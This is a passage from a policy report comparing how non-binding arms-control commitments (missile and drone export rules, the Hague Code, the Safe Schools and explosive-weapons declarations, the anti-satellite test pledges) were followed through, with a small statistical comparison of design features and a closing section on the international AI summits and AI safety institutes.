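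The evidence on drones is more direct, because sales after the United States relaxed its reading of the rules showed how much the rules had restricted them. In March 2018 the United States proposed moving slower drones out of the strictest category, but the regime works by consensus and the other members did not adopt the idea. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration made a similar change for US exports alone, treating a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. A Reaper flies well below that speed, so the presumption of denial no longer applied to it.

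A January 2021 Commerce Department rule added the change to US licensing procedures, and the Biden administration kept it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the administration issued looser guidance. CSIS reports that the guidance allowed more case-by-case review of some large missiles, drones and space rockets for partners with strong export controls.

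On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration went further, and the State Department now reviews requests for drones much as it reviews requests for piloted fighters. Drones in effect now have the exception that piloted aircraft always had. Reuters (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, and for sales to the United Arab Emirates and eastern European states that had struggled to get the best US drones.

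Whether any of this broke the guidelines is a matter of interpretation. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, made the official case as an assistant secretary of state, describing the new policy as "responsibly implementing" the presumption of denial. The presumption can be overcome, and the guidelines leave each sale to the exporting government, but a government that moves a drone out of the category no longer has to overcome it. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, calls the 2025 decision a unilateral reinterpretation. Supporters of more sales thought it did not go far enough. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* judged it "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient" and called for more radical reform of the regime.

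Keeping to the guidelines was expensive for drone makers, as the size of the Saudi request suggests, and became more so over time. A US official told reporters in 2025 that the new policy would stop the United States "ceding that space to Turkey and China". China is not a member of the regime. Turkey is, but it has exported the Akinci, a drone large enough for Category I. The United States restricted its exports for decades while it had few competitors in large drones. After others began taking its customers, it changed its reading of the rules without leaving the regime.

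### The Hague Code of Conduct

The missile regime is a group of exporters that admits new members by consensus. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, adopted in 2002, supplements it and is open to any state. States that join the code pledge to show "maximum restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, according to NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear dangers.

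The Code also commits members to declare their missile capacities and their policy on disarmament treaties each year, and to notify one another before launching any ballistic missile or space rocket. Members upload these documents to a platform that Austria manages, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes. The launch notices make states less likely to mistake a launch for an attack, since a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a ballistic missile in its first minutes.

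In 2005 only about a third of members sent in the annual declaration. Many of the others had no missiles and probably saw little point in filling in a form about them. The members introduced a shorter "nil form" for such states, and within a few years more than two-thirds of members were declaring. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2022) called the rate among states with missiles or space launchers "perfectly satisfactory", though it has reason to be generous, since the EU funds both the consortium and work to promote the Code. If two-thirds of the present 145 members declare, about 48 do not, although most of them would only have to confirm on a short form that they have nothing to declare.

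Compliance on launch notices is harder to judge. Members should send notices as early as possible, but the Code sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define which rockets count, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. A notice sent an hour ahead would satisfy the text. Of the two largest missile powers, the United States sent no notices through the Code in the Code's early years, and Russia suspended its own in 2008. The two countries had notified each other under a separate agreement since 1988, so only the Code's other members were left uninformed.

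The yearly meetings have never lapsed. The 24th took place in Vienna in June 2025, and Jordan took over the chair in 2026 (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code*, 2026). The EU renewed its support for the Code in December 2025.

None of this has required any state to give up missiles. The Code sets no numerical limit for "maximum restraint", and India, Russia and the United States have all developed new ballistic missiles as members. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. A state gives up little by telling others about a launch, particularly when satellites would detect it anyway, and the notice protects the launching state. There is no good evidence that the Code has changed which missiles its members build, though it has changed what most of them disclose.

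### The Safe Schools Declaration

Soldiers often use schools as bases, firing positions or detention centres because they are solid buildings with kitchens, walls and open ground. This can make a school a lawful target. According to *The Safe Schools Declaration*, by the Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack (GCPEA), states that endorse the declaration, launched in Oslo in 2015, promise to use guidelines that discourage military use of schools. They also promise to collect data on attacks, help victims and prosecute war crimes involving education. GCPEA, a group of UN agencies and non-governmental organisations, does much of the work of counting attacks.

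The states that endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration agreed to meet regularly, and they have also held workshops for the officials who would have to apply it. In November 2016 Norway, Sierra Leone and Zambia brought together defence and education officials and military officers from 14 of the 17 African states that had endorsed it by then, as GCPEA's *Meet on a Regular Basis to Review Implementation of the Declaration* records. Minor (2021), in *The Safe Schools Declaration*, a review for the campaign group Article 36, credits practical exercises like this with getting commitments applied. Minor also advises negotiators to plan the follow-up while drafting and to win over ministries whose priorities conflict.

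More than a dozen countries had revised their policies, practices or military manuals by January 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The manuals of Denmark and New Zealand, for instance, have passages on the military use of schools. This is clearer evidence of national policy than anything that followed the drone declaration, because the guidelines gave manual writers text they could copy. But these countries are about a tenth of the endorsing states, and some of the changes might have come anyway, since the laws of war already protect schools as civilian buildings.

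The United States endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration on 16 January 2025, four days before the Biden administration left office. Human Rights Watch (2024) had argued that endorsing would be easy because US forces already put schools on their "no strike" lists, and the main US allies had endorsed the text and found it feasible. This was a good argument for endorsing, but it also implies that endorsement would change little in what US forces did.

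GCPEA counted 8,500 incidents in 2024 and 2025, 40 per cent more than in the previous two years, with 10,600 victims, The African Mirror reported. The National Education Union's *Education under attack 2026* (2026) reports that the number of students and staff harmed was the highest on record and that the military use of schools also rose. GCPEA's director, Lisa Chung Bender, said the findings were a warning that global norms protecting children "are collapsing".

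These totals are poor evidence of the declaration's effect, because they include attacks by armed groups and by states that never endorsed it, and because better monitoring can raise the count. The closest thing to a test came in 2019, when the coalition reported that military use of schools had fallen by about half between 2015 and 2018 in the countries that endorsed in the first year and had recorded any such use. That comparison is also weak, because some of those countries joined while fighting was heavy, and military use would have dropped as the fighting did.

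Some endorsing states have departed from the text. Ukraine endorsed in 2019, and Human Rights Watch later documented Ukrainian as well as Russian troops using schools during the war that began in 2022. Yemen, which has also endorsed, had at least 63 cases of military use in 2024 and 2025 despite a truce that largely held, according to Common Dreams. Several forces are fighting there, including the Houthis, who do not answer to the government that endorsed.

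The promise is very easy to keep for a state at peace, as most of those that made it are. It can be very hard to keep when an army is short of shelter and under fire, a situation that Ukraine and Yemen have both faced since making it.

### The declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas

In Dublin on 18 November 2022, 83 countries adopted a political declaration meant to reduce harm to civilians from explosive weapons in populated areas, according to *EWIPA Dublin Conference 2022* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2022). Its main commitment is to restrict or refrain from using these weapons in populated areas, "as appropriate". States also agree to take account of indirect effects on civilians. For example, a heavy shell that lands within its normal margin of error can still hit the street beside its target and break a water main that serves a whole district.

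Unlike the drone declaration, this declaration has had follow-up conferences, hosted by Norway in 2024 and Costa Rica in November 2025. Officials from defence ministries and armed forces, as well as foreign ministries, attended the second, according to UNIDIR (2025). Membership has grown slowly, with a net gain of seven states in three years. The mine-clearance charity MAG reported that Honduras and Thailand had brought the total to 90 and that Mozambique had said it would join. Smaller meetings between conferences were planned for 2026, and the ICRC (2025) urged states to organise or attend them.

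In Costa Rica, the ICRC also recommended that each state review its own policy and practice, write an implementation plan with a clear timeline, and present the findings at the next conference. This advice suggests that some states had not yet taken these steps. The Dutch peace organisation PAX's *States must step up action against bombing and shelling* (2025) likewise called on states to turn their commitments into concrete measures.

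The declaration has no fixed reporting form, but it does have an independent monitor, a civil society project called the Explosive Weapons Monitor. The project submitted an assessment of implementation to the Costa Rica conference and keeps pages on individual countries. In a typical official account, recorded on the project's British page, Britain told other governments in 2024 that it had continued to "share good practice, learn from others, and strengthen cooperation". This does not identify any rule that British forces follow now but did not follow in 2022.

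Israel, Russia and Ukraine, whose armies have done most of the recent shelling and bombing of towns, have not endorsed the declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas (EWIPA). Campaigners have tried to use it anyway. Reaching Critical Will's *Second International Conference of the EWIPA Declaration* (2025) lists, among the papers for the Costa Rica conference, a briefing for endorsing states about Israel's use of explosive weapons in Gaza. Endorsing governments that supply or advise Israel could act on the briefing without changing how their own forces fight.

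Of the states that endorsed the declaration, the United States has since fought the most from the air. It bombed targets in Yemen in 2025 and Iran in 2026, and the Pentagon has not explained whether or how the declaration affected its choice of weapons. In 2025 the Pentagon also began cutting the offices that worked on reducing civilian harm. These cuts did not break the declaration, but they removed some of the people best placed to carry it out.

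Using heavy weapons in cities may be the hardest of the practices covered here to give up, because infantry attacking a defended town without artillery or air support will usually lose more soldiers. This largely explains the words "as appropriate", which let the commander who wants the artillery decide whether to use it.

### The pledges on anti-satellite tests

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile launched from the ground or an aircraft to hit a satellite. Testing one against a real satellite leaves wreckage in orbit that threatens every country's spacecraft. When Russia did this in November 2021, the US military counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces that day, and the seven people on the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules. *Golden Dome*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recounts the episode.

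Five months later, on 18 April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind and invited others to do the same. Canada followed in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to Arms Control Today's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The 27 members of the European Union made a joint commitment, which European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* describes as a first step towards a binding one. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that the United States and 37 other states had made the pledge by early 2025. The foundation had also collected support from 54 companies in 17 countries.

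No organisation administers the pledges, and the states that made them file no reports. There is little need for reports, because radar on several continents can detect the debris from a destructive anti-satellite test. The State Department called the US commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

Four states have destroyed a satellite this way, and only one of them has pledged to stop. The UN votes in the table are from December 2022, when the General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9 (SpaceNews, 2023).

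| State | Latest destructive test by missile | Pledge | UN vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2008 | Yes | For |
| Russia | 2021 | No | Against |
| China | 2007 | No | Against |
| India | 2019 | No | Abstained |

No such test is known to have followed the US pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because the tests were always rare. States carried out 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds between 1968 and April 2022, or about three every ten years. At that rate, one or two more would have been expected by December 2026, and the chance of none was roughly one in four. The evidence is even weaker for the United States alone. It had destroyed satellites in two tests, in 1985 and 2008, over more than fifty years, and at that rate the chance of another since 2022 was below one in five. The other 37 states that made the pledge had never run such a test.

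The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. It "solidifies what has been implicit U.S. policy since 2008", according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The United States depends on satellites more than any other country, so it gains the most from a cleaner orbit. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the wording still allows states to develop anti-satellite weapons by firing them at simulated targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) adds that missile-defence interceptors use almost the same technology. An interceptor that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometres across the ground could lift it about 1,000 kilometres straight up, high enough to reach many satellites. A country with missile defences therefore retains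 most of the anti-satellite capability while honouring the pledge.

The Lowy commentary imagines a Pentagon planner objecting that it is hard to trust a weapon that can never be tested destructively. If planners do think this, the United States gave up more with its pledge than it seems. But it had already gone fourteen years without such a test when it made the pledge, so it had evidently accepted that doubt.

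Competition has meanwhile moved to weapons that the pledges don't cover. In October 2026 China fired a weapon from an orbiting satellite. Anonymous sources told Reuters that it was an attempt to shoot down a missile launched from Earth. The US commander in the Pacific then said that China had used a launch from the ground to mask the test. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) notes that this leaves it unclear whether the missile was a target at all. *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the test left no dangerous debris field. China has not made the pledge, but the test would not have broken it, because the weapon was fired from orbit and did not destroy a satellite. The US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, has said that the United States has also tested weapons in space, without saying what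 kind.

The United States has not withdrawn its 2022 pledge, but it has stopped promoting it. In July 2026 it told a UN working group that it preferred voluntary rules for military activity in space and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour, none of which mentioned the pledge. Congress has not made the pledge law. Two resolutions supporting the UN vote lapsed at the end of the 2022 session, and the Lowy commentary found no later bill that would bind a president. Congress did pass a binding limit once, in 1985, barring US tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow did not conduct any.

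## Which design features went with follow-through

Members of the Hague Code on missiles fill in a shared form and meet every year. States that pledged to stop anti-satellite tests do neither, and the drone declaration contained little more than a promise to keep talking. Lawyers and political scientists have studied such differences for decades, mostly in trade, finance and environmental policy, and their work suggests which of them should matter for weapons declarations.

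### What theorists expect

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes agreements along three dimensions. Obligation means a rule legally binds states. Precision means the rule defines unambiguously what conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means states have given a third party authority to interpret and apply it. The three can vary independently. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, in which governments from both sides of the Cold War set out principles on security and human rights, was moderately precise, but it was not legally binding and delegated little authority. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, ranks low on all three.

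By these measures the Missile Technology Control Regime resembles the Helsinki act, because its limits on range and payload are exact, while the drone declaration is closer to the G7. Abbott and colleagues do not argue that more legalization is always better, and they leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can test whether legalization leads to compliance.

Governments often want a weak obligation. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, argues that this is partly because a state stakes less of its reputation on a promise that few people notice. In 1981 the Reagan administration said it would not undercut SALT II, an arms treaty that the US Senate had never approved, if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Reagan repeated the promise in June 1985 while accusing the Soviet side of violations. An informal promise can therefore last for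 years between rivals who watch each other closely. Informal agreements can also mislead, as when the Basic Principles Agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 was so vague that it seemed, wrongly, to show US acceptance of the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence.

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates three choices that people often treat as one: whether an agreement is legally binding, how much change it demands, and what arrangements it has for reviewing what states do. In Raustiala's account, the value of precision depends on the review. "Responsible export" could become a usable standard if a committee judged actual sales against it every year, and it might then achieve more than an exact rule that nobody checks.

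The best-known evidence on review comes from environmental agreements. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) brought together fourteen case studies, from whaling to air pollution. The project found that clear non-binding commitments with regular review can change behaviour more than vague binding ones. The usual example is the North Sea, where ministers from the surrounding states made a non-binding pledge in 1987 to halve certain pollutants by 1995, a more ambitious target than those in their existing treaties.

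*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) also covers the North Sea, along with air pollution and fishing subsidies. It confirms that states agree on ambitious goals more easily in non-binding texts, mainly because these are more flexible about who takes part and which sectors they cover. But states usually carried out binding rules better, partly because of intrusive verification and review, which can also be built into a non-binding agreement.

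Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* credits the Helsinki act's success on human rights to its regular review conferences, which gave campaigners inside the Soviet bloc something to organise around. Writing about the Paris climate agreement, Sabel and Victor say that flexible, decentralised cooperation works only with effective review. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* is more cautious, describing the studies that compare binding and non-binding obligations as inconclusive and arguing that review cannot replace political will.

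Review also needs something that can be checked. Early rules on oil pollution limited what tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could see them do it. In 1978 governments required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it no longer mixed with oil. This cost owners more, yet far more of them complied, because it was easy to check whether a ship had the tanks. The private societies that certify ships for insurers also checked for them. For military AI, the nearest equivalent to the tanks would be a named official or a test certificate that a ministry must have before it pays for a system.

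### How researchers score G7 and G20 pledges

The largest effort to measure compliance with non-binding texts covers G7 and G20 summits. After each summit, researchers at the University of Toronto select some of the leaders' pledges and score every member on each. A member gets 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The researchers average the scores and convert the average to a percentage, so that 1 becomes 100 per cent, 0 becomes 50 and −1 becomes 0.

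On this scale, G7 members have averaged roughly 75 per cent over the years and G20 members about 70 per cent. These figures make compliance look better than it is, because a government that starts on every pledge but finishes none scores 50 per cent. An average of 75 per cent could mean that members fully kept half their pledges and started on the rest, or that they kept three-quarters and ignored one-quarter. An earlier study by the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, covering economic pledges from 1975 to 1989, found an average of only about 0.31, where 1 is full compliance.

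Deadlines seem to help governments keep their pledges. In studies of finance and health pledges, the Toronto political scientist John Kirton and colleagues found higher scores where leaders had set a short timetable. Finance pledges also scored higher when finance ministers took them up. But leaders may set deadlines for things they already intend to do, and ministers tend to meet about subjects their governments care about. The scores do not correct for either. Under the same method, most NATO members would have scored 1 on several measures in the US-led declaration on the day they endorsed it.

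### The instruments compared

Ten instruments can be compared on design. Five are the declarations on drones, autonomous weapons and military AI, counting the three REAIM texts as one because the later two are follow-through on the first. The other five are the military commitments with longer or more visible records. The comparison leaves out the regional calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons because they were demands for negotiations more than promises about conduct.

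The features come from the theories above and from the tools that Article 36 lists for continuing work after states agree a text, such as review meetings, transparency reports and secretariats.

| Feature or outcome | Rule for scoring "yes" |
|---|---|
| Checkable acts | States promised a specific act or restraint, and others could identify a breach |
| Date | The text, or the decision adopting it, gives a date or fixed interval for the next meeting |
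| Shared host | An international body or at least two governments have organised the meetings |
| Form | States use a standard form or notice to tell each other what they have done |
| Producers | All the main makers, sellers or users are inside |
| Monitor | An organisation outside government regularly publishes findings on states' conduct |
| Law | Members meet in a body that can adopt binding rules, or a legislature has made the text law |
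| Outcome: meetings | At least two full meetings since adoption |
| Outcome: standard | States later adopted a text exact enough to judge a particular system or sale |
| Outcome: reporting | Most states regularly tell at least the other members what they have done |
| Outcome: policy | At least one state later issued a rule that cites or copies the text |
| Outcome: conduct | Public evidence that a state acted differently because of the text |

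The reporting rule is lenient because it counts reports that only other governments can read, which do not help outsiders. If it counted only published reports, no instrument would meet it.

| Instrument | Checkable acts | Date | Shared host | Form | Producers | Monitor | Law | Outcomes reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone declaration, 2016 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |
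| Principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Meetings, standard |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Policy |
| REAIM texts, 2023 to 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Meetings, standard, policy |
| Paris Declaration, 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | All five |
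| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Meetings, reporting |
| Safe Schools Declaration, 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Meetings, policy |
| Explosive weapons declaration, 2022 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Meetings |
| Anti-satellite pledges, 2022 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | None |

Several scores are debatable. The Pathways document from A Coruña contains requests that outsiders could check, such as naming a responsible official, but these are invitations, so a state that ignores them has not broken a promise. The United States and China endorsed the first REAIM text but not the third, so the series scores "no" on producers. The explosive weapons declaration also scores "no" because Russia and Israel did not endorse it, although the United States, Britain, France and Germany did. The US-led declaration had one plenary, one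 short of the required two. For the missile regime, the evidence of changed conduct is US restraint on drone sales, which ended when the government reinterpreted the rules.

Counted this way, the declarations on drones, autonomous weapons and military AI have reached the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Five declarations | Five other commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Continued meetings | 2 | 4 |
| More detailed standard | 2 | 1 |
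| Reporting by states | 0 | 2 |
| National policy | 2 | 2 |
| Changed conduct | 0 | 1 |

Two of the declarations led to national policy, in both cases Australia's 2026 framework, which cites them. The count of zero for reporting is more certain than the count of zero for conduct, because armed forces often keep their conduct secret.

Shared hosting goes most consistently with follow-through. States kept meeting under all six instruments that had more than one host, and five of the six also led to a more exact text or a published rule that can be traced to them. The exception is the explosive weapons declaration, which has not yet led to either, although Norway and Costa Rica have both hosted its conferences. The US-led declaration had only one host but still influenced Australian policy after that host had lost interest.

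Checkable promises were less closely linked to follow-through than the tanker example suggests. Of the four instruments that contain them, the missile regime reached every outcome and the anti-satellite pledges reached none. This is partly because the outcomes are a poor measure of pledges only to refrain from something, which give states little to meet about or report. No state is known to have broken its anti-satellite pledge. The REAIM texts reached three outcomes without containing any promise that a state could clearly break.

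Only two instruments set a fixed date, and both led to regular meetings. Four others led to regular meetings without one. The Safe Schools and explosive weapons declarations commit states to meet "on a regular basis", which may have been enough. The drone declaration's pledge to "continue discussions" did not lead to regular meetings.

Reporting took place under both instruments that had a standard form, but this is weak evidence that the forms caused it, because a form is nearly the same thing as reporting. Better evidence for having a form is that declarations rose after the Hague Code introduced a shorter one. Including the main producers did not guarantee follow-through. All of them helped write the 2019 principles, but no government has published a rule traceable to that text. Outside monitors followed four instruments, but one of these reached no outcome and another reached only one.

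The link to lawmaking may matter more than its two cases suggest. The missile regime changed conduct partly because Congress and the European Union turned its control list into law, so the effect may be due to the law rather than the regime itself. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* examines a similar question for air pollution. Some European countries were subject to both the UN's Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides, which has little enforcement, and an EU directive. The study compared changes in emissions between countries that each set of rules covered and countries that it did not, and found that the protocol's apparent success came from the EU directive. Nobody has done the same for missile exports, where the regime has few members and refusals are secret.

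### What ten cases can show

Six instruments had both shared hosts and continued meetings, and four had neither. This link is nearly circular, because states that never met twice could hardly have had two hosts. Under Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small numbers, only one in 210 random arrangements would look like this, but the circularity makes that result less impressive.

A fairer test is whether an instrument with a shared host was more likely to reach at least one of the four outcomes other than meetings.

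| | Reached another outcome | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared host | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No shared host | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The test holds the totals fixed and counts the ways six successes could fall among ten instruments. Of the 210 possible arrangements, 24 put exactly five successes among the six instruments with a shared host, and one puts all six there. The chance of a pattern at least this favourable to shared hosts is therefore 25 in 210, or 0.12. Including the 15 arrangements in the other direction that are at least as unlikely raises it to 40 in 210, or 0.19. Researchers usually look for less than 0.05. Twenty cases in the same proportions would give about 0.02.

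Of the five newer declarations, the two with shared hosts produced more detailed standards and the other three did not. Even this perfect split would occur by chance one time in ten, because two successes can fall among five cases in ten ways. The newer declarations alone are therefore too few to show whether shared hosting is linked to follow-through.

More cases of the same kind would still not show which feature led to follow-through. In the comparison, a fixed date, a reporting form, participation by producers and a link to lawmaking appear only where there is also a shared host. The Hague Code's members may send in declarations because of the form, because Austria runs the platform that collects them, or because they meet every year. Separating the effect of the form from that of the host would require a non-binding text with a good form and a single, unreliable sponsor. The seven features,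 each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and these ten instruments cover eight.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison. The missile regime and the Hague Code are included partly because they lasted, while a code that had a form, a date and two hosts but lapsed in 1995 would probably have gone unnoticed. Including such failures would weaken the link between design and follow-through. The cases also differ in age, as the missile regime has had 39 years to produce results and the Paris Declaration less than two. With seven features and five outcomes, there are 35 possible pairings, so one or two might look significant by chance.

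Every case in which states kept meeting had a shared host, and the two declarations that depended on the US government stalled after changes of administration.

### Strong designs and cheap promises

Strong design and follow-through may both result from a promise being easy to keep. Guzman points out in *The Design of International Agreements* that features which make a promise more credible also leave a government worse off if it breaks the promise, so governments weigh the two effects against each other. They would then accept forms and deadlines mainly where they expected no trouble keeping their word.

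There is good evidence for this in environmental law. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, attributes high compliance mostly to shallow commitments, much as Downs and his colleagues did. Several countries met the 30 per cent cut in the 1985 European agreement on sulphur emissions almost as soon as it was signed, because they were already cutting urban smog. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before settling how to deal with violators, and by then the countries that feared enforcement would accept only a soft procedure. Russia, which broke the rules openly, changed course because of compensation and threats of trade sanctions from outside that procedure. Victor also found that governments' reports on themselves were rarely checked closely.

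In the military cases, better reporting and verification mostly went with easier promises. The Hague Code has the best reporting system but sets no limit on missiles. The anti-satellite pledge is the easiest to verify, but it asked little of the United States. When a promise was hard to keep, such as the one to limit the shelling of towns, states added the words "as appropriate".

The Missile Technology Control Regime is the main exception, because its exact thresholds came to cost US drone makers a great deal. But the United States interpreted those thresholds more loosely once rival sellers appeared. The regime may have cost little at first and much more later, which would also fit the theory.

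The drone declaration is harder for the theory to explain. Its endorsing states promised almost nothing and could easily have accepted a yearly meeting and a one-page form, as could the states behind the US-led declaration. An undemanding promise may be necessary for a strong design, but it clearly isn't sufficient. Governments that want a strong design have room to ask for more than these texts contain.

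### Rivalry among the great powers

Another explanation is that drafting hardly matters while the United States, China and Russia distrust one another. This fits the Geneva talks well, where Russia and the United States opposed legal rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026. A better-designed meeting would not have changed that. Rivalry also explains why some states did not join the US-led declaration, and competition with China gave Washington a reason to abandon strict rules on drone exports.

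Obstruction by rivals does not explain why the drone talks ended, because the known drafters were all allies and no rival took part. The states that endorsed the US-led declaration likewise stopped meeting after an American election, and China and Russia were not among them.

Rivalry does not always prevent follow-through. Russia and the United States both belong to the Hague Code, whose members kept meeting after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The informal SALT II restraint held for several years at one of the worst points of the Cold War. In both cases, each side could see much of what the other was doing and gained something from the arrangement. Military software currently offers neither advantage, and distrust may do the most damage where nobody can check compliance.

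Rivalry therefore seems to limit how demanding a text can be, while sponsorship determines whether a process survives within that limit. The two American declarations demanded far less than rivalry would have allowed.

### Broad membership and exact wording

Victor cites what the political scientist Arild Underdal called the "law of the least ambitious program", under which a text that everyone must accept is only as ambitious as the most reluctant state will tolerate. When states can stay out, exact wording should instead reduce the number that join. Raustiala expects states facing the deepest commitments to be the least likely to join.

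More specific texts seem to attract fewer states. The most specific of the three REAIM summit texts has about a quarter fewer endorsing states than the one before it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which sets exact limits, has 35 members, while the Hague Code, which calls for an undefined "maximum restraint", has 145. The US-led declaration gained its first 31 partners after negotiators had softened it, though Depp notes that the United States issued the first draft alone, so the negotiation itself may have brought in as many states as the weaker wording did.

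Two cases break the pattern of precise wording driving states away. About 120 states endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration, which comes with guidelines detailed enough for writers of military manuals to copy. The Hague Code is vague about missiles themselves but includes precise commitments to file a yearly declaration and announce launches. Precise wording seems to deter states when it restricts something they want to keep doing, and much less when it covers paperwork or conduct they have no plans for. The testing and procurement rules in the Pathways fall somewhere between these two kinds of commitment.

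The anti-satellite pledges avoided the trade-off because governments did not negotiate them jointly. The United States announced an exact promise, and others copied it when they were ready. *The Click-and-Commit World Order* (Durkee, 2025) describes a wider turn to this model, in which governments, companies and cities post public promises instead of negotiating obligations. The United States did not have to weaken its wording to win over Russia or China, but neither has made the pledge, and it still covers only one of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile.

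## What the record implies for the AI summits

Like the REAIM series, the summits on civilian AI have a new host each time and end with a non-binding text. Four have taken place since November 2023. Unlike the military summits, they also started several projects that continued between meetings with their own staff.

### The four texts

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again. The Bletchley Declaration did not commit any government to test a model or regulate a company.

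Governments met again six months later in Seoul, with Britain as co-chair. Ten countries and the EU endorsed a declaration calling for compatible national rules and a wider network of public institutes for AI safety, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. China did not endorse it but left open the possibility of taking part in later summits. In a separate ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals before the next summit on the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Governments made no promise more specific than this at any of the four summits.

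France, working with India, renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its subject to jobs, energy use and access to the technology. Bruun and colleagues record that 62 states, the African Union and the EU endorsed the closing statement in February 2025. Its six priorities did not include thresholds. People who had long thought the summits focused too much on extreme risks welcomed the change, while the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged governments not to endorse the text. The US refused to endorse it, which observers attributed to the new administration's dislike of regulation. Britain, which had founded the series, also refused, citing national security and "global governance".

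The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 came out a day late, endorsed by 88 countries and international organisations (Fortune, 2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists wider access to AI resources, economic growth and secure systems among the declaration's seven pillars. India's IT minister also announced investment commitments of more than 250 billion dollars, NewsX reported. Fortune called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

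| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | 62 states, the African Union and the EU | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The US administration refused the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, 16 days after the A Coruña summit on military AI, whose document it did not endorse. So it does not object to every multilateral text on AI. The New Delhi Declaration stresses respect for national sovereignty, which was the administration's stated concern when it voted against the UN resolution on military AI, and sets few expectations for developers of frontier models.

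### The scientific report and the institutes

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a review of the evidence on AI risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared at Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in time for New Delhi. The report has kept its schedule through three hosts, although the Paris organisers showed little interest and left Bengio off the official programme, so he discussed the findings there only at side events.

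The report still has weak points. Time magazine reported that the United States backed the first edition but not the second. The secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, so a British government could stop the work much as the Trump administration stopped the plenaries on military AI.

Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models during the week of the Bletchley summit. Others followed, and at Seoul governments agreed to link them in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The Trump administration kept the US institute open but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety". The network also dropped the word and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results.

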